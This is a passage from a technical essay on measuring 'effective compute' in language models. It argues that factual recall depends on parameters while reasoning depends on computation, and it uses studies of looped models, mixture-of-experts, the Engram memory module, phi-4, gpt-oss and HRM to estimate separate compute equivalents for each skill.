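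Other contrasts in the paper are weaker than they look. Toolformer, a model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, has a gain of more than 20 on tests of factual knowledge and more than 7 on question answering. These are lower bounds against two different large models, GPT-3 and OPT, so the true gains could be the same. Only the translation result shows that Toolformer's gains differ between tasks, because the model did not improve significantly there despite having a translation tool.

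There are further reasons to distrust the individual figures. The inventors of a technique tend to publish the tests on which it does best. The largest PaLM had too little training data for its size, so extra compute looks less effective and the enhancements look better. Prompting a model to reason step by step was worth about 9 times as much compute on GSM8k with PaLM, but only 1.2 to 2 times as much on most of the benchmarks in a second set of results from other models.

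On Aqua, another benchmark in that second set, which consists of mathematics problems, the larger plain model scored lower than the smaller one. The proof above relies on this never happening. When it does, the calculation is not valid, and here it produced a gain of 0.05, which Davidson and colleagues call meaningless.

A nearly flat reference curve also inflates the gain, which could explain much of Minerva's figure on MATH. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes a similar effect when researchers choose a demanding accuracy threshold. Minerva would still have no single compute equivalent, because the reference curve is much steeper on some tests than on others.

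Davidson and colleagues give no figure for many programs that turn a language model into an agent, because a bare language model can't do their tasks at any scale. They also warn that a fivefold gain on one benchmark doesn't make an enhancement as useful overall as five times the compute, since compute tends to improve a model more broadly. Larsen cites their paper as evidence that effective compute depends on the benchmark.

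Later measurements use better-matched models. Epoch AI estimated that the gain from reasoning for one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was four times higher on competition mathematics than on GPQA. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment on retrieval in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*. They trained five language models with between 5.6 × 10²¹ and 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP, then let them look up passages from their training datasets while answering MMLU questions. They calculated the gain from retrieval separately for each group of subjects, using a curve fitted to the scores without retrieval.

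| MMLU subjects | Average gain over five models | Gain for the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Social sciences | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| Other | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| All questions | 4.9 | 2.9 |

At each of the five scales, the gain on the full exam lies between the lowest and highest group gains, as the interval bound predicts. Fang and colleagues fitted a separate curve for the full exam, so fitting errors could have broken this pattern.

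Those errors are fairly large. Compute estimates from the published curve for the full exam, using scores without retrieval, range from 0.68 to 1.46 times the compute actually used. A fourfold difference between groups of subjects is probably too large to be an error of this kind, although the curves for individual groups may fit less well than the overall curve.

Fang and colleagues report that the overall gain rises from 5.3 for the smallest model to 7.2 for the next, then falls. They suggest that retrieval benefits from a better base model. But the rise may instead reflect the second model's score, which is above the curve even without retrieval. Measuring each gain from the model's own position on the curve gives a steady decline, from about 7.8 to 4.

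In the same paper, two techniques moved an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, off the curve in different directions. Answering each question several times and taking the most common answer was worth 2.6 times the compute in science, technology and mathematics, but only 1.6 times in the social sciences. Retrieving passages and then ranking them was worth more in the social sciences (3.9 times) than in science, technology and mathematics (3.5 times).

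Fang and colleagues found that retrieval improved science and mathematics scores more than humanities scores, which they call surprising. Retrieval supplies stored text, so one might expect it to help most with questions that depend on memory. They suggest that scientific knowledge may be harder to absorb in training, or that the extra text gives the model room for further processing. MMLU is also a poor test of whether retrieval helps recall more than reasoning, since each of its subject groups mixes the two.

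The difference is much clearer on more specialised tests. Retrieval and ranking raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 1.5 to 74 per cent on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and from 48.7 to 56.8 per cent on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

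## Why factual recall and reasoning draw on different resources

A model cannot work out a stranger's date of birth by reasoning, so it has to guess unless it stored the date in its parameters during training. In multiplication, however, one short procedure solves far more problems than any model could store answers to. Once a model has learned the procedure, it can solve longer problems by applying it more times, which takes more computation but hardly any more storage.

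Recall depends mainly on how many parameters a model has and how often each fact appeared in training, while reasoning can also improve when the model does more computation per answer. In a dense Transformer, storage and computation grow together because every parameter stores information and is used to process every token. This helps explain why recall and reasoning improve together in ordinary language models. Some newer designs increase storage or computation separately, which shows how each affects recall and reasoning.

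### What it takes to store a fact

Real-world knowledge is hard to count, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They drew these details at random, so they knew how much information each one carried. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, so specifying it took about 16 bits. A whole biography, excluding the name, took about 47 bits. They used a trained model's accuracy to calculate the fewest bits it could have stored.

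Models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. At that rate, one person's details take up roughly two dozen parameters. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the finished model's parameters to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter, although the training compute was the same.

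These figures imply that recall takes a lot of compute. To hold ten times as many facts, a dense model needs ten times as many parameters. If each fact has to appear as often as before, the model also needs ten times as much text, so training compute rises 100-fold.

They also imply that storing facts takes less compute with a larger model than with longer training. Suppose a developer cuts the number of times each fact appears in training from 1,000 to 100. The model must be twice as large to hold the same facts, but it trains on a tenth as much text, so training takes a fifth of the compute.

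Ordinary training text is much less tidy than a set of biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part of useful text with seven parts of junk, the model's capacity to store facts that appeared 100 times fell 20-fold. For facts that appeared 300 times, it fell only threefold. Putting a special marker at the start of each useful passage reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold, apparently because the model learned which text was worth storing. Two models with the same size and training compute can therefore differ widely in recall because of their data.

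Estimates of storage capacity vary. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter from Morris and colleagues, published after the 2-bit estimate, and treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters, and 100 passes through the data, to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database. In all these studies, storage grows with the number of parameters.

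### More computation with the same parameters

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested looped language models, which send their internal signals through the same stack of layers several times before predicting each token. Each extra pass adds computation but no parameters, so the model's storage doesn't grow.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the biography test on models with 1 million to 40 million parameters. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they used one pass or four.

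The reasoning test consisted of nested arithmetic expressions in which every result is the remainder after division by 23. The models had to answer without writing out any working. Guessing would be right about 4 per cent of the time.

| Layers | Passes | Accuracy, 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
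| 3 | 4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 | 1 | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 12 | 1 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

The two-layer model's accuracy on the longest problems rose from 7.5 to 78 per cent with six passes instead of one. Six passes through two layers take about as much computation as one pass through twelve, but the twelve-layer model scored only 34.8 per cent. The looped model has about a sixth as many parameters in its layers, so at 2 bits per parameter those layers could hold about a sixth as many facts. It would therefore have higher reasoning-equivalent compute than the twelve-layer model on the longest problems, but lower knowledge-equivalent compute.

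Looping didn't always help. Two passes through six layers did worse than one pass through twelve on problems with 16 operations, and about as well on problems with 24.

Zhu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why repeated passes can help. Suppose a model has stored many direct links, such as who taught whom, and must determine whether a chain of them connects two people. In one pass, it can join pairs of short chains into chains twice as long. The number of passes grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length, and the model needs no new facts. Their proof applies to a simplified Transformer, and they don't claim that it explains the measured results.

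These models are small and the tasks are artificial, but studies of ordinary text have found similar results. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) reports that, in earlier comparisons at equal training compute, looped models consistently had worse validation loss than non-looped models and did worse on tests of stored knowledge. On reasoning benchmarks, they closed the gap or did better. If researchers used validation loss to calculate effective compute, looping would seem to reduce effective compute even where it improved reasoning.

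Zhu and colleagues' larger looped models, called Ouro, have 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters and match ordinary models with 4 billion and 8 billion on most benchmarks. This saves parameters, and therefore memory, but not computation per token, because four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 5.6 billion.

### More parameters with the same computation

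Mixture-of-experts models add storage with little extra computation, because each token uses only a few of the experts. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biography test, a model with 32 experts used only 8.8 per cent of its parameters for each token, yet a dense model stored just 1.3 times as much per parameter. The mixture-of-experts model could therefore hold nearly nine times as many facts as a dense model that used the same computation per token.

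Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, compared this gain in memory with the effect on reasoning. They first trained dense and mixture-of-experts models to memorise phone books with between 100,000 and 3 million entries, and recorded the largest book from which each model could recall at least 90 per cent of the numbers. A model's total number of parameters predicted the result, regardless of how many were active, meaning used for each token. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many.

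They then trained models to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 50 points. On this task, the number of active parameters was the better predictor of performance, and adding experts helped only a limited amount.

Jelassi and colleagues prove a related result for a one-layer mixture-of-experts model that must decide whether a two-step path connects two points in a graph. The model has to fit everything it gathers about the graph into one vector before an expert processes it. Adding experts doesn't lengthen the vector, so if the vector is too short, the model can't solve the problem however many experts it has. A somewhat wider dense model can. When the task is to memorise arbitrary labels, however, a mixture-of-experts model can divide the examples among its experts, so it needs far fewer active parameters than a dense model.

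The same split appeared in models trained on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. Mixture-of-experts models roughly matched dense models with the same total number of parameters on tests of world knowledge, but did worse than them on common-sense and mathematical tests. The larger mixture-of-experts models also had a wider gap than dense models between accuracy on mathematical problems from the training data and accuracy on new ones, which suggests that they memorised more.

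Extra experts can improve reasoning too. In a larger experiment, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, trained a dense model with 4.1 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 26.7 billion. Both used 3.8 billion parameters per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The experts raised the score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 33.0 to 48.8 per cent. They also raised scores on MATH from 15.2 to 28.3 per cent and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 35.5 to 58.4 per cent.

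Part of this improvement may come from remembering formulas and standard methods, but it still shows that storage can matter a good deal for mathematics, at least until a model has enough of it. Jelassi and colleagues claim that as the number of experts grows, the benefit for reasoning levels off while the benefit for recall continues. The large gain from a single step up in size is compatible with that claim.

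A later study, *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025), varied total parameters, active parameters and the number of experts per token under fixed compute budgets. Recall improved with more parameters, but reasoning did best at a particular ratio of training tokens to parameters, so a model could have too many parameters for its data.

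### Parameters or data at a fixed budget

Developers of ordinary dense models face a similar choice when they divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and training text. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues asked whether the best division is the same for recall and reasoning.

They used nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters. At each budget they trained models of several sizes, changing the amount of training text to keep the compute roughly constant. They plotted the loss against model size, fitted a U-shaped curve and took its lowest point as the best size.

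Roberts and colleagues measured skills with 19 datasets, including TriviaQA for factual knowledge and HumanEval for programming. They used code as a proxy for reasoning because they thought reasoning was too hard to define. They scored each model by its loss on the correct answer, which changes more smoothly than the percentage of correct answers. To avoid fitting their conclusions to particular tests, they formed their hypotheses on one group of datasets and checked them on another.

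Larger models trained on less text did better on knowledge questions, while smaller models trained on more text did better on code. This difference appeared on all the datasets used to form the hypothesis and held on the others. It also fits the calculation from the biographies, where doubling the model's size took much less compute than repeating each fact ten times as often.

A simple explanation would be that the training text contained different amounts of material relevant to factual recall and to reasoning. About 58 per cent of the text came from documents rich in facts and 20 per cent from documents containing code. To test this explanation, Roberts and colleagues trained new models on other mixtures, in which factual text ranged from 22 to 85 per cent and code from about 11 to more than 80 per cent.

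The best model size for both skills rose with the share of relevant text, but it rose faster for knowledge questions. At any given share, knowledge questions also needed more parameters than code. Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress. Code follows rules that a model can reuse, but knowing one person's employer does little to help it predict another's.

Roberts and colleagues' results for different programming languages fit this idea. Models tended to need more parameters for tests that covered many languages, including rarer ones, than for tests in Python alone. Writing code in an unfamiliar language requires the model to remember more syntax and function names, so code is only a rough stand-in for reasoning. They say other kinds of reasoning may behave differently.

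Because compute was limited, the data mixture was varied only at the smallest budget, 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is more than a million times below the EU threshold mentioned earlier. The difference between knowledge and code is well supported up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, but the evidence for the data mixture correction doesn't extend that far.

### Effective compute from validation loss

Developers usually choose a model's size by its loss on a validation set, which is text held out of training. Many estimates of effective compute use the same kind of loss. Roberts and colleagues tested how much the choice of text matters by comparing FineWeb, a collection of web pages; FineWeb-Edu, its more educational subset; and The Stack, a collection of code.

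As the training data included more code and less factual text, the loss on both web collections rose steadily and the loss on The Stack fell. None of the three validation sets gave a balanced measure of factual recall and reasoning. With some training mixtures, the best model size measured on a web collection was nearly 50 per cent larger than the best size measured on The Stack. With the standard mixture, the best size differed between validation sets by over 30 per cent at the smallest compute budget and by over 10 per cent at the three largest.

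Training a model of somewhat the wrong size wastes little compute, because the loss changes slowly near the bottom of the U-shaped curve. Under the Chinchilla scaling law behind the formula quoted earlier, a model 50 per cent larger than it should be wastes only about 5 per cent of its compute. The choice of validation set affects effective compute much more, because it determines which skill counts as progress.

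In one experiment, Roberts and colleagues increased the share of code in the training text at the smallest compute budget. This reduced the loss on code tests by more than keeping the standard mixture and moving to the next larger budget did. With the standard mixture as the reference recipe, the new models therefore have an effective compute above that larger budget on code. On FineWeb, their loss is worse than the reference's, so their effective compute is below the amount actually used. The architecture and training compute are the same in both calculations.

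Mixing web text and code in the validation set would give a number in between, but the developer would have to choose the proportions, which raises the same weighting problem discussed in the previous section.

Models with the same loss on the same validation set can still have different skills. Jelassi and colleagues compared dense and mixture-of-experts models with equal perplexity, which is calculated directly from loss. The mixture-of-experts models did better on world knowledge and about the same on reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues found that among models with the same training loss, those that used more active computation reasoned better.

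Effective compute calculated from loss would be the same for the models in each of these comparisons. This is a serious limitation for systems with unusual designs, because a developer could report no change in effective compute after a substantial change in what the system can do.

### A memory module that also helps reasoning

Cheng and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University tested a memory module called Engram and found that it improved reasoning as well as recall. The other experiments so far suggest that adding memory could improve recall alone.

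Engram is a module with a large table that the model learns in training. At each position in the text, the module converts the last two or three tokens into addresses by a fixed rule and fetches the entries stored there. A gate then controls how much of the fetched material is added to the model's internal signals, so entries that don't fit the context have little effect. The model reads only a fixed number of entries per token, so the table can grow without adding computation.

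To make a fair comparison, Cheng and colleagues started from their mixture-of-experts model with 26.7 billion parameters. They reduced the number of routed experts from 72 to 55 and used the freed parameters for a 5.7-billion-parameter table. The total size, the number of active parameters and the training text stayed the same. They also trained a version with 39.5 billion parameters, including a table of 18.5 billion.

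| Test | Mixture of experts, 26.7 billion | Engram, 26.7 billion | Engram, 39.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU (mixed) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH (reasoning) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (code) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

At equal size, the memory module raised scores on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, by 5 points, but raised scores on PopQA, a test of factual recall, by only 0.2. The reference curves for the two benchmarks may have different slopes, so these gains don't translate directly into compute. Still, the result is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if the module improved only recall.

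The small change in recall is less surprising if storage depends on total parameters, because the experiment exchanged one kind of storage for another and left the total unchanged. When Cheng and colleagues enlarged the table, PopQA rose by a further 1.8 points and TriviaQA by 1.1. BBH also improved, while MATH stayed level and HumanEval fell. The researchers suspect that the larger model needed more training.

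The researchers attribute the reasoning gains to Engram saving computation that ordinary models spend on recognising familiar phrases. In an example they take from earlier work, a model needs about six layers to turn the words "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a representation of the right person. Engram lets the model look up part of this pattern at once, which leaves more layers for the rest of the problem. The internal signals at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without Engram.

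Cheng and colleagues also switched off the table in a trained model. The model's TriviaQA score fell to 29 per cent of its original level, but it kept 93 per cent of its score on a reading test whose answers were in the supplied text. They conclude that the table is the main store of factual knowledge. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the model had learned to rely on the table throughout training. Without the table, it may fail to recognise the names in a question and so be unable to reach facts stored in its other layers.

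The Engram experiments also show that models can differ far more in a specific ability than a compute-equivalent gain based on loss would suggest. After 46,000 training steps, the Engram model had the same loss as the mixture-of-experts model after 50,000, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.09. Both models then received the same extra training on long texts. On a test that required finding several items planted in a long document, the Engram model scored 97.0 per cent and the mixture-of-experts model 84.2.

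Later work supports the general approach, but its evidence on separate skills is weaker. *FactorEngram* (2026) describes a modified Engram that outperforms both a plain Transformer and the original Engram overall, with the largest gains in finding information in long texts. Its models have only 340 million and 1 billion parameters. *NGM* (2026) proposes a similar module that needs no training, and reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also combines lookup by short token sequences with a context-dependent gate.

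### Computation that helps recall

Extra computation can also help a model retrieve facts it has already stored. The 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model scored 41.2 per cent on MMLU with one pass through its layers and 67.5 per cent with four, using the same parameters both times. Zhu and colleagues found that extra passes helped most in subjects that rely on reasoning and less in those that rely on knowledge. However, the model had trained with four passes, so stopping after one may have made it worse at everything.

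Better evidence comes from questions that need a single fact and no deduction. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models did 6.9 per cent worse on average on recall tests when the researchers made them answer without written reasoning. When explicitly asked to think step by step, the models did 0.8 per cent better than they did by default.

*Thinking to Recall* identifies two reasons for this effect. First, each token of reasoning gives the model another round of computation, which can help even if the words mean nothing. Second, the model may write down related facts that lead it to the answer. A model that can't immediately name the venue of a band's first concert might recall the band's home city and then the venue.

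Written reasoning helps much less with facts that the model hasn't stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), models trained to think before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts stored in their parameters, but only 5 to 15 per cent of those that were not. Thinking also helped more with facts that were harder to retrieve. It improved Gemini-3-Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on questions that reversed the usual direction of a fact and 12 points on direct questions.

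If a new training method improves only a model's ability to find stored facts, the model's knowledge-equivalent compute will rise even though it holds no additional facts. Researchers can reduce this effect by turning off written reasoning for both the new system and the reference models, but the result will then underestimate what the system can recall in normal use.

Reasoning tests also depend on stored knowledge. Even the arithmetic puzzles above require a model to store the rules for adding and multiplying with remainders, and a model fails questions that chain several facts together if it lacks one of the facts. Looping helped with both because the problems needed little knowledge or the training had supplied it. A system with very little stored knowledge could do well on such puzzles and still fail at medical diagnosis, which requires knowing the diseases to reason about the symptoms.

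## Measured systems that reason better than they recall

In OpenAI's own tests, its small open model gpt-oss-20b solved 92 per cent of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition but answered only 7 per cent of a set of short factual questions correctly. As a general language model, it can attempt every question in both tests. Some other systems with good reasoning scores can't, because they only solve grid puzzles or only play board games. The further a system departs from an ordinary pretrained language model, the harder it is to assign it an effective compute.

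### Small language models trained for reasoning

A small model has little room for facts, so its developers may prefer to concentrate on reasoning. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has called the goal a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that gives up as much encyclopaedic knowledge as possible in exchange for general ability. Such a model would look up most facts when it needed them. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites Karpathy's post but points out that a model has to understand the context and acronyms in a question before it can search well, so it needs a fair amount of knowledge to begin with.

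OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and its larger sibling, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. Both are mixture-of-experts models. The smaller has 20.9 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion for each token, and the larger has 116.8 billion and uses 5.1 billion. After pretraining, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach them to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives these scores, in per cent, without web search or other tools:

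| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.7 | 92.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| MMLU (mixed) | 85.3 | 90.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 6.7 | 16.8 |
| PersonQA (facts about people) | 15.5 | 29.8 |

The larger model took almost ten times as long to train. Its SimpleQA score is two and a half times as high, but its AIME score is only 0.8 points higher, which is less than one problem out of 30. Both models score near the maximum on AIME, which hides a real difference between them. When OpenAI set both to their lowest level of reasoning effort, the larger one led by 13 points.

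Longer reasoning therefore closed most of the gap in mathematics. In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in 19 open models. Some models with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched others with more than 30 billion by reasoning for longer. All five benchmarks cover mathematics or science, so the finding provides little evidence about recall.

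OpenAI does not publish the models' training compute, but the model card allows a rough estimate. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. If OpenAI achieved 40 per cent of that speed, the total is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chips are twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the total would be 6 × 10²⁴ if OpenAI used those instead. The smaller model would have used roughly 3 to 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

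Epoch AI quantifies gpt-oss-20b's lead over GPT-3, which used about as much training compute, by fitting a curve to the MMLU scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. It estimates that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year. MMLU tests both recall and reasoning, and a purely factual test might show a much slower decline. Testing this would require SimpleQA scores for GPT-3 and its successors. The gpt-oss model card compares its models on SimpleQA only with o4-mini, whose training compute OpenAI has not disclosed.

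gpt-oss-120b had a similar recall score on a second closed-book test. Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, used an automated system built on GPT-5 to generate 6,000 difficult questions on 42 professional and academic topics from authoritative sources. They gave the models no tools and told them to answer only if confident. They describe gpt-oss-120b as about as accurate as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered 16 per cent correctly. The best models, Grok 4 and GPT-5, reached 39 per cent. Among models with public parameters, larger ones were clearly more accurate.

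The headline result, the Omniscience Index, is harder to use because it subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. A model that refused every question would score zero and come fourth out of 36. Llama 3.1 405B, an older and much larger model, does well on the index partly because it guesses less, although newer models beat it on general benchmarks. An estimate of knowledge-equivalent compute should use accuracy instead, though accuracy also falls when a model declines questions it could have answered.

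### Trading recall for reasoning in phi-4

Microsoft's phi-4 is an ordinary dense Transformer with 14 billion parameters, but other language models wrote much of its training text. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) compares it with GPT-4o, a larger model that the report describes as phi-4's teacher. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on MATH (80.4 against 74.6) and GPQA (56.1 against 50.6), but scored only 3.0 on SimpleQA against GPT-4o's 39.4.

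Microsoft trained phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens, using an estimated 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that training took 21 days on 1,920 H100 chips. At full speed, those chips could have performed about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, so the estimate implies Microsoft used about a quarter of their capacity, which is plausible.

Abdin and colleagues argue that models learn reasoning more easily from text written by a language model, because each token follows from the ones before it. A person writing up a mathematical solution may begin with the final answer, which a model reading from left to right cannot predict. Synthetic text supplied 40 per cent of phi-4's training tokens, and the model went through it almost 14 times. Ordinary web pages supplied 15 per cent, and the model went through them little more than once. A fact that appears on only a few web pages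 would therefore be repeated very little during training.

The team tested the trade-off in short training runs of a trillion tokens, mostly with models of 7 billion parameters. They held a quarter of the text fixed and varied the rest. Compared with the mixture they finally chose, filling the rest with synthetic text raised the MATH score by 4.0 points and lowered the TriviaQA score by 3.0. Dividing it between synthetic text and web pages lowered MATH by 0.7 points and raised TriviaQA by 6.9. Each run at 7 billion parameters used about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, so the differences came from the text alone.

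Leaving out web pages altogether had a larger effect. Abdin and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion parameters on synthetic text alone. It scored 4.9 points higher on MATH than phi-3-medium, phi-4's predecessor, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA. Another version, with half its text from synthetic rewrites of web pages, scored 8.1 points higher than phi-3-medium on MATH and 7.7 points lower on TriviaQA. The team therefore put web text rich in facts back into the mixture, although this slightly lowered the average score in the short runs.

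Phi-4's SimpleQA score understates how much it recalls. The score combines the proportion of all questions a model answers correctly with the proportion it gets right among those it attempts. During post-training, Microsoft taught phi-4 to decline questions it would probably get wrong, but it also began declining some it might have got right. Before post-training, phi-4 scored higher than Qwen 2.5 14B, an Alibaba model of the same size, which scored 5.4. Abdin and colleagues consider the final model's behaviour better despite its lower score.

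TriviaQA is a fairer comparison because the team used it to test the models before post-training. Phi-4 scored only 0.7 to 1.5 points below phi-3-medium on TriviaQA, and more than 8 points above it on MATH. The new recipe seems to have improved reasoning a good deal and left recall roughly unchanged.

### Estimating phi-4's compute equivalents

Researchers need a reference family to convert these scores into compute, and few published families are suitable. The models in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) range from 1 to 27 billion parameters, but Google trained them by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. The usual formula for training compute leaves out the compute used by the larger model.

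Qwen 2.5 is the best available reference for phi-4, because Abdin and colleagues tested its 14- and 72-billion-parameter versions using the same prompts and scoring. If Alibaba trained both versions on the same number of tokens, the larger one used about 5.1 times (72/14) as much compute. For each test, the reference curve is a straight line through the two scores, plotted against the logarithm of compute.

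On MATH, for example, the reference gains 4.4 points when compute rises 5.1-fold, and phi-4 scores 4.8 points above the smaller model, Qwen 2.5 14B. Phi-4's reasoning-equivalent compute is therefore 5.1 to the power of 4.8/4.4, or 6.0 times the compute of Qwen 2.5 14B. The last row of the table uses phi-3's SimpleQA score of 7.6 in place of phi-4's, on the grounds that the two models recalled about equally well before post-training.

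| Test | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 72B | phi-4 | Equivalent compute (Qwen 2.5 14B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 75.6 | 80.0 | 80.4 | 6.0 |
| GPQA | 42.9 | 49.0 | 56.1 | 35 |
| SimpleQA, as reported | 5.4 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 0.44 |
| SimpleQA, with phi-3's score | 5.4 | 10.2 | 7.6 | 2.1 |

If Qwen 2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, its 14-billion-parameter model used 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Phi-4's reasoning-equivalent compute is then about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP from MATH and 5 × 10²⁵ from GPQA. Its knowledge-equivalent compute is about 7 × 10²³ FLOP from the reported SimpleQA score and 3 × 10²⁴ with the substitute. Relative to the 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP Microsoft used, this is about 11 or 62 times as much for reasoning and 0.8 or 3.8 times as much for recall. A different token count for Qwen 2.5 would change all of these estimates in proportion, but not the ratios between them.

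The GPQA estimate is very unreliable. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score from a single run has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the reference line depends on a difference of 6.1 points between the Qwen models. The multiple would fall from 35 to about 10 if the larger Qwen model had scored 3.5 points higher, and rise to about 4,000 if it had scored 3.5 points lower. The MATH estimate is much more reliable because phi-4 scored almost the same as the larger Qwen model, so it requires little extrapolation.

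The shape of the curve matters less. An S-shaped curve through the same points leaves the MATH multiple at 6 but lowers the GPQA multiple to about 27 and the reported SimpleQA multiple from 0.44 to 0.23.

The choice of model family could matter more. Llama 3.3 70B is almost the same size as the larger Qwen model, but it scored 20.9 on SimpleQA, about twice Qwen's score. On MATH, it scored 66.3 in this test and 77 in its developer's own, both lower than Qwen. Compared with the Llama models, Qwen 2.5 is itself stronger at reasoning than at recall, so using Llama as the reference would make the gap between phi-4's reasoning and recall look larger than it does here.

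MATH and the two SimpleQA figures suggest that phi-4's reasoning-equivalent compute is 3 to 14 times its knowledge-equivalent compute. The lower end is more plausible, because the upper end counts the questions phi-4 declined as facts it didn't have. The imbalance is real but far smaller than the 3,000-fold gap in the earlier invented example, so a single effective compute figure for phi-4 would be imprecise but not absurd.

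By this measure, phi-4 is even weaker at following instructions than at recall. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about format, it scored 63.0, while the two Qwen models scored 78.7 and 85.0. Extending the line through the Qwen scores down to 63.0 gives phi-4 an effective compute of about a sixtieth of the smaller Qwen model's. The extrapolation is too long for that figure to be accurate, but Abdin and colleagues agree that the weakness is real. On DROP, a reading test, the larger Qwen model scored lower than the smaller one, so the calculation gives no valid answer.

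Qwen 2.5 is a poor reference for gpt-oss-20b. The SimpleQA score of gpt-oss-20b lies between those of the two Qwen models, but its GPQA score of 71.5 is far above both. Extending the GPQA line to that score gives an estimate of more than 2,000 times the compute of Qwen 2.5 14B. No Qwen 2.5 model comes close enough to test this estimate, and gpt-oss-20b wrote long chains of reasoning, which the Qwen models were not trained to do. A useful estimate would need a family of reasoning models of several sizes, with published training compute and closed-book scores.

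### Puzzle solvers with almost no world knowledge

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has only 27 million parameters and doesn't process language. Sapient, a research company in Singapore, presented it in June 2025 with results on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Sapient reported a score of 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark's first version.

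In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, checked the claim on hidden puzzles. HRM solved 32 per cent of them, which ARC Prize calls impressive for such a small model. It solved 2 per cent of the puzzles in the harder ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize does not consider meaningful progress.

HRM's ARC-AGI-1 run, including both training and answering, cost $148.50. At $2 an hour for an H100, that would pay for about 74 hours, or at most 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is less than a three-thousandth of phi-4's training compute. HRM scored 32 per cent, but ARC Prize's experiments show that this score does not measure the same thing as it would in a language model, so it may not reflect the very large efficiency gain that the compute figures suggest.

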